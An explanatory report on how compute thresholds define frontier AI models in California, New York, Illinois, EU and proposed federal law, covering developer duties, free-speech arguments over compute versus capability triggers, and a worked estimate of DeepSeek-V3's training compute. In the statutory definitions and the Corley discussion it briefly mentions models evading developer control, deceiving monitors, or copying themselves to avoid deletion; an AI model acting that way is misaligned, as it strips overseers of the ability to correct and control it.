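# How efficient AI models fall below the compute thresholds in frontier AI laws

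## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much computation developers used to train an AI model. The law covers models above the cutoff or presumes them to be risky, and most of its duties don't apply to models below it. California, New York and Illinois have each set the cutoff at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union has set a lower one at 10^25. Lawmakers in all four places had in mind a small group of general-purpose models that could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human direction, or escape their developers' control.

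Training compute is only a proxy for a model's danger, which depends on what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less compute, so a model can fall below the threshold while matching models well above it. The law then treats these models differently.

### Operations, training compute and capability

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Training a language model consists almost entirely of such steps. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer uses them to predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process, regardless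 of how fast the computer performs them.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 of them would take 58 days. In practice, they would take more than twice as long, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

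Lawmakers could treat this total as a rough sign of a model's ability because of what researchers call scaling laws. In 2020 a team at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute, if allocated well, cut their measure of error by about a tenth. In 2022 a team at DeepMind corrected the earlier guidance on allocation, finding that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in roughly equal proportion. Lower prediction error has tended to go with better programming, translation and answers to scientific questions, though particular skills sometimes improve abruptly in ways that nobody could have predicted from the curve. Each curve applies to only one way of training, and a better algorithm or better data shifts the whole curve, so that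 a model reaches the same error with fewer operations.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so the student gains abilities from the teacher without repeating its training run. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original run. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer, including any long reasoning beforehand. Each of these can make a model more capable than expected from its training compute.

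### How 10^26 became the usual figure

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26-operation threshold to American policy by requiring developers to report to the federal government on models above it. No model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The first to cross it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

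The same commentary finds no strong technical basis for the figure, and the timing at least partly supports this. No model was above the threshold when it was set, so nobody could have measured whether models above it were more dangerous than models just below it. The figure is a power of ten slightly beyond the largest systems of the day, which looks more like a forecast of how much compute the next generation would use than a measure of danger.

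The order is no longer in effect, but state laws still use its threshold. Illinois's cutoff matches it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, and the wording comes from California's law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of that statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including computing power used in the developer's later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that a developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

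New York's legislature had passed its own version in June 2025, which included a minimum compute cost of $100 million among its tests. An amendment in March 2026 replaced that test with California's language, and Illinois then adopted nearly the same definition. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, says the three statutes appear deliberately coordinated. California's covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office to incident reporting, and Illinois's adds outside audits. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses California's figure. A model that falls outside California's definition will therefore generally fall outside the others too.

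The EU's threshold, in Article 51 of the AI Act, is ten times lower, and crossing it creates only a presumption of "systemic risk". A developer can rebut that presumption by showing that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models.

| Instrument | Compute figure | Company-size test | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26 | None | Revoked | Signed October 30, 2023; revoked January 20, 2025 |
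| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In effect | Signed September 29, 2025; in effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 19, 2025; amendment signed March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from January 1, 2028 |
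| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 (a presumption) | None | In effect | Has applied since August 2, 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US) | More than 10^26 | Over three years, "large": revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; "very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill, not enacted | Introduced July 23, 2026 |

Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect so far. It took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect at the start of 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

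The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had not advanced further by early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors may well have to reintroduce it.

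The bill still matters to drafters because it would displace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind that the bill's preemption clause targets. A model below the federal cutoff would then not be covered by a state frontier law either. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in all three statutes that let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, once the state has recognized it.

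### What a developer owes once a law covers it

The duties all revolve around one defined term. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
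- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

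The statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the words "frontier model". A model trained with less than 10^26 operations therefore cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense, even if its answers would guide a user through making a nerve agent. The cutoff determines which dangers the statute recognizes as well as who files reports.

A developer that has trained a frontier model, or has begun a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, is a "frontier developer" and has a first set of duties regardless of its size. A second set applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table draws on the statute in AGORA, the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's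 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
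| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay toward the cost of oversight | Large only | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
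| Retain an independent auditor every year | Large only | No | No | From 2028 |

In the lower tier, a small frontier developer's transparency report only has to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it, and doesn't have to address the model's dangers.

Incident reporting is the heavier duty for a small company. A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, that causes death or injury. It can also be a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident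 that threatens imminent death or serious injury.

Even that duty may be hard to enforce in New York. The law's civil penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face a fine under that clause.

Most of what the public and the state learn about risk comes from the upper tier, especially the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across state bills and foreign rules that developers should implement and publish such frameworks. In its framework, a company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, how it protects the weights from theft, when it brings in outside evaluators, and how all of this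 affects its decision to release a model or use it widely inside the company. The company chooses the content but must comply with it. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Under SB 53, developers send the summaries on internal use in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule, and they cover even models that outsiders have never seen.

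Illinois goes furthest in verifying developers' claims. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor must be able to see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute's requirements on its framework and reports, and a developer could faithfully follow a weak framework.

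In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, and keep the model secure. The provider must also report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c), according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state laws contains such a power. The sponsors' summary calls the Secretary's power the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

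### Two models of equal capability

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue is about to release either Model A, trained with 2×10^26 operations, or Model B, trained with 5×10^24. Model B needed only a fortieth as many operations because the company used better algorithms and trained it on a stronger model's outputs. The two models score the same on every test, including tests of how much they would help someone trying to make a dangerous virus. On the 20,000 chips of the earlier example, running at full speed, A would take 116 days to train and B just under three.

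With Model A, the company is a large frontier developer in California and, from January 2027, in New York and Illinois. It must publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessment results, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and report to the state if it later loses control of the model and someone dies. With Model B, it has none of these obligations. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. Model B's compute is also half the EU threshold, so the EU does not presume that the model poses systemic risk, though the European Commission has a separate power to designate a model because of its capabilities. Had Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's emergency power would cover Model A but not Model B.

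Little would change if the same company had trained both models. A would make the company a large frontier developer, but its framework would have to cover only its *frontier models*, and only the release of a frontier model would require a transparency report. The company could therefore release B without covering it in the framework or publishing a transparency report for it.

None of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which release becomes illegal, so the company could release Model A after completing the required paperwork. The ordinary law of fraud, negligence and computer crime applies to both models. The difference is that the public and the state get less information about Model B, because the company does not have to publish an account of its risks, send the state confidential summaries, report incidents or, in Illinois, undergo an audit.

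California's legislature foresaw part of this. It wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. It said it was waiting to avoid burdening smaller companies. But Model B comes from a company with $2 billion in revenue and is behind the frontier only in training compute.

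## Choosing what triggers the law: compute, capability or content

Models A and B get different treatment because of the drafters' choice of trigger, the fact that brings a model or its developer under a law. A compute trigger depends on how many operations went into training. A content trigger depends on what a model's output contains. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, such as guide a novice through growing a virus, whether or not anyone has asked it to. It would have treated A and B alike.

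Content triggers suit some AI laws, such as California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, which applied to deceptive AI-made images, audio and video about elections. They suit catastrophic risk badly, because a law that applies only once a model has produced working instructions for a nerve agent applies too late. They also conflict with the First Amendment. A federal judge blocked nearly all of AB 2839 within weeks of its signing and struck it down in August 2025. The choice for a frontier law is therefore between compute and capability. One argument for compute is practical, and another, which matters only in the United States, comes from free speech law.

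### The practical case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Compute tends to rise with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes much the same case and adds that compute is a plain number and that nobody can train a model without it.

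A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training data and reserve the chips in advance. Some duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, are useful only if they apply that early, since the weights can be copied as soon as they exist. SB 53 relies on such estimates when it covers developers from the start of a run.

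Developers can't test a model's capabilities before the model exists. This problem came up in California in 2024 with SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An early version excused a developer from most duties if it could certify, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The state Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer would have to train the model to find out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee responded in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that a developer unable to certify could still go ahead under safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the arrangement confusing and proposed amendments to delete the exemption. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that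 treated every model above the cutoff as inherently risky.

Compute is also easier to check afterwards than capability. A large training run leaves chip orders, electricity bills and cloud invoices, many of them held by other companies. SB 1047 would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model and ask what it was for. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but not what information about viruses the resulting model can provide. The result of a capability test also depends on who runs it and how hard they try to draw the capability out.

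The last practical advantage is that small developers can ignore the law. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, put the cost of training a covered model at more than $100 million. A university lab or a start-up fine-tuning someone else's model for a few thousand dollars knows it is far below the threshold without paying for a biological-weapons evaluation.

All this supports using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI recommend. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto was even less enthusiastic about compute thresholds. It wrote that if lawmakers use them at all, the thresholds may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", a passage reproduced in the Assembly privacy committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Such a filter needs a second stage and a way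 to catch the models it misses. The EU can catch them through the Commission's power to designate models. The three state laws provide no further review of models below the cutoff, so the practical case only partly justifies these laws.

### The free speech case for compute

The First Amendment bars the federal government and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. How strictly courts review a law under it depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message.

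The leading case is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), about an Arizona town's rules for outdoor signs. Gilbert allowed large signs for political and ideological messages, but signs giving directions to an event such as a church service had to be small and could stay up for only a few hours. Because the rules depended on a sign's topic, the Supreme Court held that the code was content-based, whatever the town's motives, and applied strict scrutiny. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

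A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to the federal law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. Its main justification was to keep the data of some 170 million American users from China. The justices found this justification content-neutral and unanimously upheld the law.

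The argument for a compute trigger follows from these two cases. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a law that covers models because of what they can tell people looks content-based, like Gilbert's sign code. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't refer to any topic, and an official could apply it without reading anything the model has produced. Courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

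The supposition at the start comes from court cases about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. A district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but it never issued another because the government relaxed its export rules.

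*Bernstein* is therefore weaker authority than its fame suggests, and a model is harder to treat as speech than Snuffle, Bernstein's program. The panel confined its reasoning to code that people write and read. Model weights are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can read as an argument. But a language model's answers are ordinary sentences, and people have a recognized interest in receiving information as well as giving it. If a court decided that releasing a model isn't speech, restricting its release would raise few First Amendment problems, whichever trigger the law used.

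### Compelled statements about risk

The compute argument is about which models a law covers, but not what the law requires of their developers. Most of the duties in SB 53 require developers to publish information or report it to the state, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech.

Businesses have less protection from compelled speech than individuals do. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. In *Zauderer*, that interest was preventing deception, but the Ninth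 Circuit also accepts public health and safety.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court found that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It added that requiring someone to deliver a particular message is itself a content-based regulation of speech.

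Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 come closer to frontier AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a California law that required social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It held that these reports went beyond commercial facts and forced companies to take positions on contested political questions, so strict scrutiny applied and the provisions would probably fail. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court took a similar view of a duty to report on the risk that online services would expose children to harmful material. A duty to report on catastrophic risk is close to this in form, so it could face the same objection.

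Some of SB 53's duties are more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than others. The small developer's transparency report, which includes the model's release date and languages, is about as factual and uncontroversial as a disclosure can be. An incident report mostly describes something that happened. The large developer's framework and risk assessments, however, require judgment about how dangerous its product is. A challenger would call that a forced opinion on a disputed subject, and could cite opponents of SB 1047 as evidence of the dispute. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that SB 1047 made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok".

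California would have good answers. The statements concern the company's own product, unlike the notice in *NIFLA*. The company chooses its own risk thresholds and wording. The harms are deaths and destroyed property, whereas the reports in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* dealt with which lawful speech a platform should carry. These answers seem strongest for cyberattacks and loss of control, which have little to do with the meaning of a model's output. They are somewhat weaker for weapons, where the harm comes from the model's explanations to people.

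Changing the trigger would not settle this dispute. If a court held that the framework duty fell outside *Zauderer* and compelled a message, it would apply strict scrutiny whether the law selected models by compute or by capability. A compute trigger could then hurt the state's case, because strict scrutiny requires a close fit between a law and the danger it addresses. In *Reed*, the Court faulted the town of Gilbert for restricting some signs while allowing others that caused the same clutter. A challenger to SB 53 would likewise point to a model like B, which is as dangerous as A but exempt from every duty.

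### Singling out large developers

Courts can also be suspicious of a law because of whom it burdens. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Vermont had restricted drug companies' use, for marketing, of pharmacy records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, but let researchers and others use the same records. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it disfavored marketing as a kind of speech and drug manufacturers as a kind of speaker. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Court struck down a tax on paper and ink with an exemption so generous that only a few large newspapers paid. It did so without finding that the legislature had meant to punish anyone.

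A large AI developer could base an argument on these cases, because the compute cutoff and the revenue test together place the heavier duties on only a few companies. Wiener had promoted SB 1047 by saying it would reach only "a very small handful" of developers.

The argument that a revenue threshold unconstitutionally discriminates between speakers would probably fail. The Court has said that a distinction between speakers calls for strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference about what they say, and revenue is a poor proxy for any opinion about AI. Legislatures routinely spare small firms the cost of paperwork, and California's Legislature gave that reason in SB 53's findings. *Minneapolis Star* is different because it involved a special tax on the press, and such taxes have their own history. The Court upheld the TikTok law even though it named a single company, but it stressed that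 its ruling was narrow, and it relied on that company's ties to a foreign adversary. A size test gives challengers something else to attack, but the compelled risk assessments are a more serious target.

### Whether a capability trigger regulates speech or function

The trigger matters most in a law that restricts models instead of requiring statements about them. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act could also stop a covered model. In both, compute only determines which models can be restricted. The restriction depends on a finding about what the model might do, so a drafter who defines covered models by compute may still have to defend a judgment about capability.

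Such a judgment is arguably content-based because of how evaluators measure the capability. To learn whether a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, they ask it questions about biological weapons and grade the answers. The law then applies because the model answers well on a particular subject. In *Reed*, the Supreme Court warned that defining speech by its "function or purpose" can be a subtler way of regulating its message. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a closer precedent. A federal statute banned giving terrorist groups training or expert advice, and some human rights advocates wanted to teach such groups how to use international law peacefully. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct. The Court disagreed as to these plaintiffs, because whether they broke the law depended on what they said. The statute allowed them to pass on general knowledge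 but not to teach a specific skill. SB 53 makes a rather similar distinction when it refers to "expert-level assistance" in making a weapon.

Those who argue that a capability trigger regulates function can cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but held that the ban on posting it was content-neutral, because the law targeted what the program did when a computer ran it, regardless of what it conveyed to a reader. That reasoning fits a model that breaks into a power company's network by itself, or copies itself to another server to avoid deletion. The Supreme Court also softened *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), holding that a billboard rule isn't content-based merely because an official has to read the sign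 to apply it. By the same reasoning, a capability rule isn't necessarily content-based because applying it involves grading a model's answers.

Courts are still working out how far this reasoning applies to software that selects or generates speech. In August 2026 a judge in California refused to block SB 976, a state law on addictive social media feeds for minors. The judge reasoned that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the platform's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That view helps a state defend a rule about how a system behaves. But a chatbot composes its own sentences rather than arranging other people's posts, and another judge could easily find that this difference matters.

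The answer probably depends on the capability and on how the law is drafted. The original SB 1047 had an alternative test that covered any model trained with enough compute to match the general performance of a 10^26-operation model on commonly used benchmarks. Such a test singles out no subject and looks nearly as neutral as a compute count. But a general score is a less accurate measure of danger than a biology test, so a drafter who uses one reduces the constitutional risk at the expense of accuracy. A law could also survive even if a court found it content-based. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court applied demanding scrutiny and still upheld the statute, deferring to Congress and the executive on how to prevent terrorism. A state's interest in preventing the spread of nerve-agent recipes would be at least as strong, though courts may defer less to a state legislature than to Congress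 on national security.

### The reasons California's legislators gave

The committee analyses of SB 1047 and SB 53 give only practical reasons for the 10^26 figure. If worries about free speech had shaped that choice, the analyses would be a natural place to find evidence of it.

Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models of early 2024 had probably used about 10^25 operations. A model above 10^26 would therefore be larger than any yet tested. Safety tests on existing models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities yet, so he thought it prudent to start testing with the next generation. The committee noted that President Biden's executive order also used the 10^26 figure.

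The same committee criticized the benchmark alternative as vague, asking who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". Industry groups complained that the definition gave developers "little to no certainty". By June 2024, the definition no longer included the benchmark clause and paired the compute figure with a training cost of $100 million.

A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a covered developer. Under that version, the definition should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether it covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. These criteria are nearly the same as the advantages that Heim and Koessler list. According to the draft findings, the 10^26 threshold captured only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars, though the committee's amendments appear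 to have removed that sentence.

By September 2025 the bill was close to its final form, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed it again in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The analysis reproduces an industry letter that objects to the focus on large developers, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the size of the fines. Neither the letter nor the rest of the analysis includes a First Amendment argument.

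Legislators in Sacramento knew how to raise free speech objections to AI bills. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) described such objections to bills on chatbots, AI training and content labels, in hearings the day before the committee took up SB 53 in July. A commentary on SB 1047 from AEI, a Washington think tank, had complained that hardly anyone in the technology industry knew about "the First Amendment problems with all AI regulation".

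The closest thing to a speech protection in either bill is the exclusion for information that a user could find elsewhere. But the Assembly committee said in 2024 that its purpose was to leave out information anyone could easily find online, so it concerns how much difference a model makes. Although legislators may have had private legal advice, the published evidence doesn't show that California chose 10^26 to avoid a First Amendment problem. The lack of First Amendment discussion may even help the state in court, because a record focused on cost, timing and verification suggests that the Legislature wasn't targeting anyone's message.

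### Rulings up to December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes its two main claims: that the law compels speech, and that it takes trade secrets without compensation. xAI also argued in its motion for a preliminary injunction that the law is unconstitutional on its face under the Due Process Clause. It brought the speech claim only as the law applied to xAI itself.

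On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while xAI's case proceeds. He criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also said xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, but the judge decided only that the law could stay in force for now.

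xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which appears not to have ruled yet. In July 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. California defends the law as advancing "an important governmental interest", Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports, and that phrase belongs to intermediate scrutiny.

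Drafters could learn a good deal from the appeal about how far a state may go in making AI developers describe their products. A summary of training data is closer to plain fact than a catastrophic-risk assessment is, so a loss for California would put SB 53's frameworks in serious doubt, but a win would not establish that they would survive a challenge. The appeal would not test the compute trigger, because AB 2013 has no compute cutoff and applies to generative AI systems that developers make publicly available to Californians.

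## Counting a model's training compute: DeepSeek as a worked example

A cutoff of 10^26 operations is only useful if people can tell whether a model exceeds it. Developers usually estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, and outsiders can do the same if the developer publishes those two numbers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, published them for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The two models became the standard example of capable models built with little computing power.

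### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The active parameters are those the model uses to process each token, which in a simple model means all of them. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backward from the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter, two to find how the parameter should change and two to pass the error back to earlier parts of the model.

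V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute was therefore about a thirtieth of the threshold in the US state laws and about a third of the EU threshold.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware used. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this main stage of training, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At 10^15 operations a second, a chip would perform 9.6×10^24 operations in that many hours. The formula's total is about 34% of that, which is normal for a training run. Both sets of numbers come from DeepSeek, but their agreement makes it less likely that the company understated the run.

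SB 53 sets a compute threshold but doesn't prescribe a method for calculating a model's training compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe both methods, which are approximate. The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. An error of 10% or 20% would not move V3 across a threshold, but it can change the result for a model close to one.

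### Why V3 needed so few operations

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but the formula counts only the 37 billion that are active for each token. Most of the model consists of many small networks called experts, a design known as mixture of experts. For each token, a router selects eight of them to run alongside a shared expert that processes every token, and the rest stay idle. The model can store what it learns in all 671 billion parameters, but each token takes only as much compute as it would in a 37-billion-parameter model. If all 671 billion had been active, training on the same text would have required 6×10^25 operations, 18 times the actual number and well above the EU cutoff.

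The design is hard to train because the router may keep sending tokens to a few experts while the others learn little. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training error, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router's scores after each training step, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. It also trained V3 to predict tokens beyond the next one, so that the model might learn more from the same text.

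DeepSeek also saved computing time by doing most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can ruin a training run at this lower precision, so the company kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision and rescaled numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value wouldn't distort the rest of its group. It first tried the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

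Mixture of experts reduces the number of operations, so it helps keep a model below the threshold. Low-precision arithmetic lowers the cost of each operation but not the number, because an 8-bit multiplication is still one operation under a statute that counts "integer or floating-point operations". DeepSeek's scheduling software, which kept chips calculating while data moved between them, also lowered the cost without changing the count. These savings would have mattered under New York's original bill, which also used the cost of the compute as a criterion.

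### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which many people took for the cost of developing the model. The company calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Besides the main training stage, those hours include 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

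The figure covers one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. A calculation based on chip rent also leaves out salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning in post-training from a model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include that model's own training.

R1's reported training cost is even easier to misread, because it leaves out the millions of dollars DeepSeek had already spent on V3, whose base model R1 started from. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost at about $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at the same rental rate. Most of this paid for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. About two thirds went to R1-Zero,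 an experimental forerunner of R1.

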